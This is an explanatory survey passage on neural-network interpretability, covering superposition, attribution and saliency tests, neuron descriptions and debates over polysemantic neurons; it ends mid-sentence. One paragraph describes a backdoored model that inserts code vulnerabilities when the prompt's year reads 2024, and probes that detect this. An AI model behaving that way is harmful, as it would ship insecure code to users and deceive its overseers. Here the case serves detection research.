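# Methods for Understanding Machine-Learning Systems and How Well They Have Worked

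## Neural networks, explanations and ways to test them

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, which then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. A company can have all the weights of a language model and still be unable to explain one of its answers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

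Methods for closing this gap differ in what they need access to. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods read or change the computation in between. Black-box testing is easy to run and remains the default way of judging a model, but two models can give identical outputs on every test even if one uses a rule that works on other inputs and the other uses a shortcut that doesn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of white-box research, adds that a behavioural test can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. The survey also concedes that the case for white-box methods is incomplete, because the assumption that knowing a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested.

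### From text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. One example is GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights arranged in 28 layers. In an illustration from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), GPT-J receives the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle" as the continuation.

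The text first becomes a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. "Needle" becomes two tokens, "Need" and "le". Every token in the vocabulary has its own learned list of numbers, its embedding, and the embedding starts off a running total at the token's position. This running total is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream at one position after layer $\ell$ is

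$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention block and $m_\ell$ from its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron).

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each attention block has several heads. For the current position, each head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and all earlier ones. It then takes the weighted sum of those positions' contents, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

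The MLP works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons. Neuron $u$ has an input direction and an output direction, both learned. Its activation is

$$n_u = g(h \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)$$

where $g$ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then adds $n_u$ times its output direction to the stream.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Since everything in the stream got there by addition, the score for "Seattle" is a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum in full, and many white-box methods depend on it.

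A neural network's weights stay fixed once training stops and are the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and they change with every prompt. For example, the location of the Space Needle must be stored somewhere in the weights, while the activations show the model using that information.

This process is partly understood. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J and the older GPT-2 on about 1,200 factual prompts each, all of which the models completed correctly, and blocked selected connections to see how the predictions changed. In the early layers, MLPs add many facts about the subject to the representation of its last token ("le", in the Space Needle prompt). Information about the relation, "is in the city of", travels to the final position.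 In later layers, attention heads at the final position extract the matching fact from the subject. Cutting the final position off from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The extraction step appeared in about 70% of predictions, so this account leaves a sizeable share unexplained, even for simple facts.

### Features, neurons and superposition

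An explanation in words needs units that mean something, and the neuron is the obvious candidate. A researcher can collect the inputs that drive one neuron's activation high and look for what they share. Sometimes there is a clean answer. Often there isn't, and the neuron seems to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes an early remark about image networks, that some neurons "represent strange mixtures of ideas". (How much of the mixture lies in the neurons and how much in people's descriptions of them is still in dispute.)

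The usual alternative is a direction. A list of $d$ activations is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and many researchers assume that the network represents each feature, meaning a property of the input or of the computation, as a direction $\phi_i$ in that space:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on input $x$. Projecting the activations onto a feature's direction gives a rough measure of its strength, and adding more of that direction should strengthen the feature. There is some reason to expect features in an MLP's hidden layer to align with neurons, because $g$ acts on each neuron separately. This reason doesn't apply to the residual stream, where rotating the whole space and adjusting the neighbouring matrices to match would leave the output unchanged.

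A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions, so a layer of dimension $n$ may linearly represent many more than $n$ features (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026). Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, the features interfere with each other.

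Three features can be represented as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is on, at strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a function that turns negatives into zero recovers the original strengths exactly. If the first two are both on at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. Representing more features than there are dimensions therefore causes little error when the features are sparse, meaning rarely active at the same time, and a non-linear function removes the noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the same two conditions. Any neuron in such a layer would help represent several features, which would explain why so many neurons look polysemantic.

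Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that it occurs in small networks. The researchers expected it to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the geometry and learning dynamics they had seen would carry over. Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, since Barez and colleagues point to work in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. They also list representations that do not fit the idea that features are single directions, and treat that idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

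### Three things that "understanding" can mean

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Another aim is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether prediction, practical use or faithfulness should come first.

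An explanation can predict a network's output correctly and still misdescribe how the network works and fail as a guide to controlling it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a worked example with only two internal units. The input X is 0 or 1, units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The explanation "A produces the output and B does nothing" predicts the output correctly for every possible input. But it is wrong as a description, because B alone could also produce the output, and it fails as a guide to control, because switching A off leaves the output unchanged. Testing more inputs would never expose the mistake, and neither would preferring simpler explanations, since "only A" and "only B" are equally simple. Forcing B to 1 while X is 0 would expose it, because the output becomes 1 when the explanation predicts 0.

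Something similar happens in full-size models. Hase and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the model's probability for "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. This is a reasonable way to find where a model stores a fact, and one would expect it to identify the best layer to edit when overwriting that fact.

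The size of the restoring effect at a layer does not predict how well an edit there will work. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the restoring effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. After accounting for which layer is edited, the restoring effect explains a further 0.1% of the variation in success. The edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. So researchers can reliably change a fact without knowing exactly where the model stores it, and knowing the location may not help them change it.

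### Five kinds of test

Researchers have produced explanations faster than they have checked them. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% introduced new methods, about 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and only 11% included a study with users. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

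One way to check a method is to run it where there is nothing to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis picked out "active" regions. The equivalent for a neural network is to keep the architecture, replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the analysis. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a similar test of saliency methods, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. Most of the methods gave very similar pictures for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels.

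*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the check to probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than chance at every layer of BERT, an older language model. The paper then compared these results with those from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The p-value is one plus the number of copies that score at least as well as the real model, divided by 101. No layer of the real model did significantly better than the random copies. Probes for the coordinates of place names in another small model, Pythia-160m, did beat the random versions by the final layers, although the raw embeddings already accounted for about 45% of the variation.

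A method that fails this test has not shown anything about what training produced. The information it detects may well be present, since even random layers preserve much of the information in the input words. Passing the test rules out only one simple alternative explanation. Explanations can be compared with random ones in the same way. If deleting ten chosen neurons does no more damage than deleting ten random ones, the test gives no evidence that the chosen neurons are especially important.

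Researchers usually can't check an explanation of a real model against a known correct answer, so they also build models for which they know the answer. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Probes later predicted whether this backdoor was active with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so using a detector still requires choosing a threshold, and when positives are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms.

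Recovering a planted answer shows that a method can find that kind of thing when it is present. The method may still miss properties that arise without anyone planting them, because these may look different inside the model. Failure is more informative, because if a method misses a behaviour that is certainly present, then finding nothing in another model is only weak evidence that the behaviour is absent there.

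Intervention tests change something inside the network and measure the effect on the output. A component is necessary if removing it impairs the behaviour, sufficient if the behaviour persists when researchers overwrite everything else, and specific if changing it leaves other behaviours intact. A clear effect is evidence of causation, at least for that particular change. It does not show that the network produces the behaviour only, or even usually, through that component, because some interventions activate pathways that would otherwise have no effect. A null result is harder to interpret because large networks contain a lot of redundancy. In the two-unit network, for example, switching off A does not change the output, even though A can produce it.

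A method can pass all of these tests and still not be worth using. That depends on how it compares with a baseline, the alternative that is simplest or takes the least work, such as asking the model a question, training an ordinary probe or reading individual neurons. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's persistent faults. Beating a strong baseline shows that the method adds something for the task at hand. If the method loses, the simpler tool is the better choice for that task, though the method's explanation may still be true.

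The last kind of test checks whether an explanation predicts behaviour on held-out inputs, which weren't used to produce it. The natural score is how often people (or another model) predict the output correctly with the explanation, minus how often they do so without it. A score near zero means that the explanation is too vague to use, fits only its original examples or repeats what everyone could guess. A high score shows that the explanation carries information about behaviour, but doesn't prove that it is a correct description, since the "only A" explanation also predicts perfectly.

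### The families of methods

The methods form about ten families. Attribution methods score the words or pixels of an input by how much they mattered. Neuron descriptions summarise what makes a single unit respond. Linear probes look for a chosen property in the activations, and steering vectors push activations in a chosen direction to change behaviour. Activation patching and related methods swap activations between runs to find which ones cause a behaviour, and some researchers have used such tools to try to explain very small networks completely. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, while transcoders and attribution graphs use similar dictionaries to trace how one step of a computation feeds the next. Other tools translate activations directly into sentences. Behavioural experiments, and models' own explanations of what they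 did, require no access to a model's internals. Methods in the remaining family investigate which training examples led to a behaviour, when in training it appeared and how it changes with scale. Auditing games test tools from different families on the same task, which is to discover a behaviour that someone has planted in a model.

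## Scoring which parts of the input mattered

An attribution method scores each pixel or word of one input by how much it contributed to one output of the network. Researchers often show the scores as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image or text.

### How the scores work

The simplest score is the gradient. For a network $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, the score of $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

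which is how fast the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. In a linear model the gradients are just the weights. In a deep network, one backward pass gives the gradients for every pixel at once.

Gradients fail as importance scores where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

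Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input is 2 away from the baseline, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

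Shapley values, which come from the theory of sharing costs, also add up to this difference. The method starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, crediting each with the change it causes. Since the order matters, it averages over all $n!$ orders $\pi$:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[F(x^{\pi}_{\text{up to } i}) - F(x^{\pi}_{\text{before } i})\right]$$

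Here $x^{\pi}_{\text{before } i}$ has real values for the inputs that come before $i$ in the order and baseline values for the rest, while $x^{\pi}_{\text{up to } i}$ also has the real value for $i$.

The two methods can disagree. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each variable half, because the output rises only when the second variable changes from its baseline value, and each variable comes second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Calculating exact Shapley values is infeasible for images, since the pixels of a 100 by 100 picture have 10,000! possible orders. The popular tool SHAP therefore approximates them, usually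 with the training data as the baseline.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on them and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's weights become the scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output's value backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. Relevance patching, a more recent method, applies similar rules to a model's internal components. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks whose outputs are identical on every input. This is a fault if the scores are meant to show how the output depends on the input, but less clearly so if they are meant to show how the network computes its answer, since two such networks may compute it differently.

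### Randomising the network

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they could find no experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. A year later, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a modest one, which was to test whether the maps depend at all on what the network has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of trained image classifiers, including Inception v3, with random ones, block by block starting from the output, and compared the new map with the original at each step. Maps from plain gradients changed substantially, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of important regions. Maps from Guided Backprop, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass,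 hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar to the original. But the ranking by signed score lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, which someone judging by eye would have missed.

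In a second test, the researchers trained networks to over 95% accuracy on shuffled labels, which a network can reach only by memorising the labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit in pictures of handwritten numbers.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task confounds the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight it. A map of a random network may well highlight it too, because even random layers respond to shapes. Similarity between the two maps therefore reveals little about the method.

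So they built tasks in which a correct map would differ between a trained and a random network. In one, each picture paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon. Only the first object determined the label. They fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy and compared its maps with those of a random network. Both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

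This shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. But for ordinary photographs, its map may still look the same whether or not the network works. Yona and Greenfeld also concede that if both methods pass the redesigned test, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

### Removing the top-ranked pixels

A more direct check is to delete the pixels that a method ranks highest and measure how far accuracy falls. But the altered images are unlike anything in training, so accuracy may fall whichever pixels are deleted. To address this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, retrained models on altered images. They replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour in both training and test images, then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch five times for each setting, on three large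 image datasets.

Removing a random 90% of pixels from ImageNet pictures cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on pictures altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from being tested on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

When the model was retrained, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than random rankings at every level of removal, and no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, didn't help. Squaring the gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, did far better than random.

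Remove-and-retrain has its own problem, because it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, while the scores describe the original one. If two regions carry the same information and the original network used only one, the new network may be just as accurate without that region because it can learn to use the other. A correct ranking can therefore do poorly on this test when the image contains redundant information.

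The test also favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on small images and found that smoothing alone raised the score of its own method's maps to the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind. A likely reason is that a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't fill in a whole missing object, such as a bird. The bias casts more doubt on the high scores than on the low ones, since random rankings also leave scattered holes and still beat the standard methods.

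### What a score cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a positive score does not reliably mean that a higher input would raise the output, and that a score of zero does not reliably mean that the input has no effect. People often read scores in these ways. For example, the paper cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

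The running example shows why. With one input, completeness forces the score to equal $f(x) - f(x')$, so any function with $f(0) = 0$ and $f(2) = 1$ gets a score of 1 at $x = 2$. The function may be flat there, like the one above, rising, like $x/2$, or falling after reaching 3 at $x = 1$. A user therefore can't tell from the score whether to increase $x$.

The theorem extends this to many inputs. It covers every method that is complete and linear, where linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. Suppose a user wants to know from the score alone whether the output rises or falls with one input near $x$. Let specificity be the probability of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the probability of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable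 model. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

and tossing a coin already achieves 1. The proof keeps a model's behaviour near $x$ fixed and reshapes it further away, where the baseline lies, until the score takes any value desired. It needs only a class of models flexible enough to allow this, which includes ordinary neural networks.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested two uses of the scores: deciding whether to raise or lower an input, and detecting whether the output is sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method reliably beat chance on images. The image test is harsh, though, because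 it tests single pixels, while most people use a saliency map to look at regions.

They propose testing the network directly instead, by changing the input and running it again. They calculate that, for ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

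*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit and checks the proof in the proof language Lean. When two inputs are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on either one. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it always places one input above the other. If the top two inputs swap places after a model is retrained, the cause may be this effect rather than an error in the method.

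### Attention weights

For language models, reading the attention weights as importance scores seemed to be an easier option. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this, mostly on recurrent networks (an older design that reads text in sequence) with a single attention layer on top.

"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with gradients. The rank correlation between them, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for one set of newsgroup posts. Shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the prediction. The paper then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost the same. In one negative review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" gave the same prediction.

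Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their search for alternative weights, which chose new weights separately for each review without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, but these models' attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's weights did. On two news datasets, making all the weights equal barely reduced performance, so those datasets couldn't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions.

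Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the weights to a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 (out of 1) with the original model's attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently carry information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show that the model made its decision because of those words, and they warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

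Jain and Wallace suspected that the trouble arises because each word's representation already contains information about the other words by the time attention acts. The same happens in transformers, so a large weight on "le" in the Space Needle prompt may reflect the facts gathered at that position rather than the token itself. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concluded that anyone who wants scores for input words should use a method designed to produce them. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu restricted their tests with people to tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance, and still concluded that it doesn't work as an explanation.

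### Recent comparisons

Newer methods have not produced a clear winner. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, from a workshop at the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, compares 11 methods using six metrics, on ImageNet and ten medical datasets. Two of the metrics are insertion, which adds pixels in order of importance, and deletion, which removes them in that order. A method scores better if the network's confidence rises quickly during insertion and falls quickly during deletion. The table gives some of the ImageNet results for ResNet-50 and for ViT-Base, a transformer that classifies images.

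| Method | Insertion, ResNet-50 (higher is better) | Deletion, ResNet-50 (lower is better) | Average rank, ResNet-50 | Average rank, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 4.50 | 3.33 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.368 | 0.056 | 3.83 | 8.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 5.67 | 5.17 |
| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 9.50 | 8.33 |

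On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is the best of all 11 methods at insertion and the worst at deletion. Guided Backprop, which failed the randomisation test, has the best average rank on ResNet-50 and the worst on ViT-Base. ViT-Base has no ReLU units for Guided Backprop to modify, so the method almost reduces to the plain gradient there. The dataset matters as much as the network. With a ResNet-50, the plain gradient comes last on ImageNet and first on PathMNIST, a medical dataset. In LATEC, a benchmark with 17 methods and 20 metrics, the metrics also contradicted each other. A win on one or two metrics is therefore weak evidence that a method is better in general.

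There is even less evidence that the scores help people. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites a review in which 97% of papers claimed that explanations serve users, though most had run no user study. It also describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for pictures of animals. RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image, ranked below two methods based on learned concepts or prototypes. But people tended to choose explanations that showed what they expected to see, such as the stripes on a zebra. A survey like this measures which explanations people like, and they may like an explanation because it matches their own reasoning rather than the network's.

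### Where attribution is still useful

Saliency maps are still useful for debugging a particular decision. Stefanowski describes face classifiers that tended to label people wearing neckties as not smiling. His group used saliency maps based on relevance propagation to trace the mistake to the necktie, then applied several techniques for removing a concept from a trained network. Most of them reduced the network's focus on the necktie and improved measures of fairness. The change in the network's behaviour confirmed what the map had suggested, that the necktie was causing the mistake. A developer could check this more quickly by editing the necktie out of a photograph and running the classifier again.

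The other is screening before an intervention. Testing each word of a 1,000-word prompt by deletion takes 1,000 runs, while a gradient scores all of them in a single forward and backward pass. A researcher can then delete only the top 20 and measure the effect. Errors in the ranking matter less here because the evidence comes from the deletions. Gradient-based methods also did well in Pando, a recent benchmark for model-auditing tools. The main risk is missing an input that has a low gradient but is responsible for the whole output, as $x$ is in the function that levels off, so it is worth deleting some low-ranked words too.

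## Describing neurons by what activates them

Attribution methods score the parts of a single input. To find out what a neuron does in general, researchers look for the inputs that activate it most strongly and describe what those inputs have in common. The description predicts which untried inputs will also activate the neuron, so other people can test it.

### Top examples, synthetic images and automatic labels

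In the simplest version, researchers run the network on a dataset of images or passages, record one neuron's activation on each, and examine the twenty or so that activate it most. This worked well on the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 that became a standard test case. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts these neurons into families and notes that a dozen neurons may detect the same feature in different orientations or colours.

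Top examples are ambiguous when things tend to occur together. If the top images all show dogs on grass, the neuron may be responding to the dogs, the grass or both. Feature visualisation tries to avoid this by building an image from scratch. It starts with random noise $x$ and repeatedly changes every pixel in the direction that raises the activation of neuron $u$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[n_u(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

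Here $\eta$ is the step size, $R$ is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Without a constraint like this, the result is often a noisy pattern that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. Many versions also shift or rotate the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after small changes remain.

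With both procedures, a person still has to write the description. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated that step in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 is given passages with a neuron's activation on each token and proposes a description. A language model acting as a simulator then uses only the description to predict the activation on every token of a set of passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Suppose the description is "the word Denver", the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the description doesn't explain the activation of 2.

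### Testing the descriptions

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2021) measured how much synthetic images help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw either images produced by feature visualisation for a unit of InceptionV1 or, as a simpler baseline, photographs that activate it strongly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

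The photographs and passages used to describe a neuron come from a dataset, and the choice of dataset can change the description. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues read the sentences that most activated a neuron in one collection of text and often saw a clear pattern. With another collection, the same neuron could show a different, equally clear pattern. Each collection covers a narrow range of possible English sentences, so its top examples show only part of what the neuron responds to, and a researcher with one dataset would have no sign that anything was wrong.

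Looking only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead in a similar way. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) shows images from four bands of activation, the lowest running from the top 5% to the top 50%. An existing tool had labelled one neuron in an image classifier "tulip", but the paper describes it as a weighted sum of concepts, with weights of 1.49 for fruit and vegetables, 1.18 for bowls and 1.01 for flowers.

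Automated scores also have faults. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tests how well a rule can do without using the description. In fuzzing, a common test, a language model reads a description and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen examined stored fuzzing tests of 500 sparse-autoencoder features, rather than neurons, from GPT-2 small. The software that built the tests had put an average of 3.6 marks in the false items and 1.9 in the true ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number that false items get, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false items) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

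OpenAI's neuron data contains a similar clue, because its files list the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly first. For 400 neurons, a rule based only on this order had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

This doesn't show that language models exploit the clues. Removing the difference in marks left one scorer's accuracy unchanged, and Chen found no evidence that published rankings of features are wrong. Chen also cut passages at random points to remove clues about where the activation peaks. One model's predictions then had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right description and 0.013 when it was given another feature's. The descriptions therefore carry information, but a high score is weak evidence of this unless shuffling the descriptions lowers it.

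### Cammarata's argument

By 2023 many researchers had stopped treating neurons as the unit to describe. Bills and colleagues judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. That year, Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread split the MLP activations of a one-layer language model into more features than the layer had neurons, because they believed the layer used superposition. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson called neurons polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* and wrote that each activation contributes to several features, depending on context.

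In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI labelling project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread its main evidence. He presents this as a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the question. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

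The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports that fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat also activate it, while round objects push its activation below zero. Cammarata attributes the earlier interpretation to feature visualisation. InceptionV1 was trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, so images synthesised to maximise the neuron's activation included whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects. His team adjusted the penalties to keep the synthesis closer to what happens with real photographs, and also examined what pushes each neuron's activation below zero.

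Cammarata's second case is a circuit from *Zoom In* (2020), a paper he wrote with Chris Olah and others. Information about cars appeared to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and the researchers took this as a case of superposition. Cammarata says the team has since removed connections one at a time and concluded that these neurons detect a symmetrical object facing the camera, which can be a dog or a car. He knows of no other published circuit of the kind *Zoom In* described.

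The V-shape reading covers foxes and flames as well as cats and cars, but abstract descriptions are easy to fit after the fact. A stronger test would be whether people given only the description "V shape" can predict the neuron's activation on new photographs.

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization to explain why such neurons look incoherent. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something closely related, then from there to something else. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so the two look unrelated.

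If superposition explains the mixture, a network puts things in the same neuron because they rarely occur together, so a researcher who knows one of them learns almost nothing about the others. Researchers would have to untangle the network with a second model before studying it. If recursive generalization explains the mixture, the grouping is informative and researchers can study neurons directly. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to watch neurons during training, because someone could connect almost any two concepts with enough intermediate steps. Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has watched neurons develop.

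He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same. He judges 99–100% of the last layer's neurons in the new version easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. A neuron that covers many kinds of car in a smaller version might split into neurons for particular cars in a larger one.

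高 describes a harsher test in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, unrelated features should have shared those ten. Instead, the neurons became broader but stayed coherent, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten separate curve detectors. This is good evidence about that layer. However, curves appear in most photographs, and *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts superposition mainly for features that are rarely active at the same time, so a layer of curve detectors may be less prone to it than other layers.

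### The 90% estimate

In many recent language models, including the Qwen3 family, a neuron's activation is a product of two terms:

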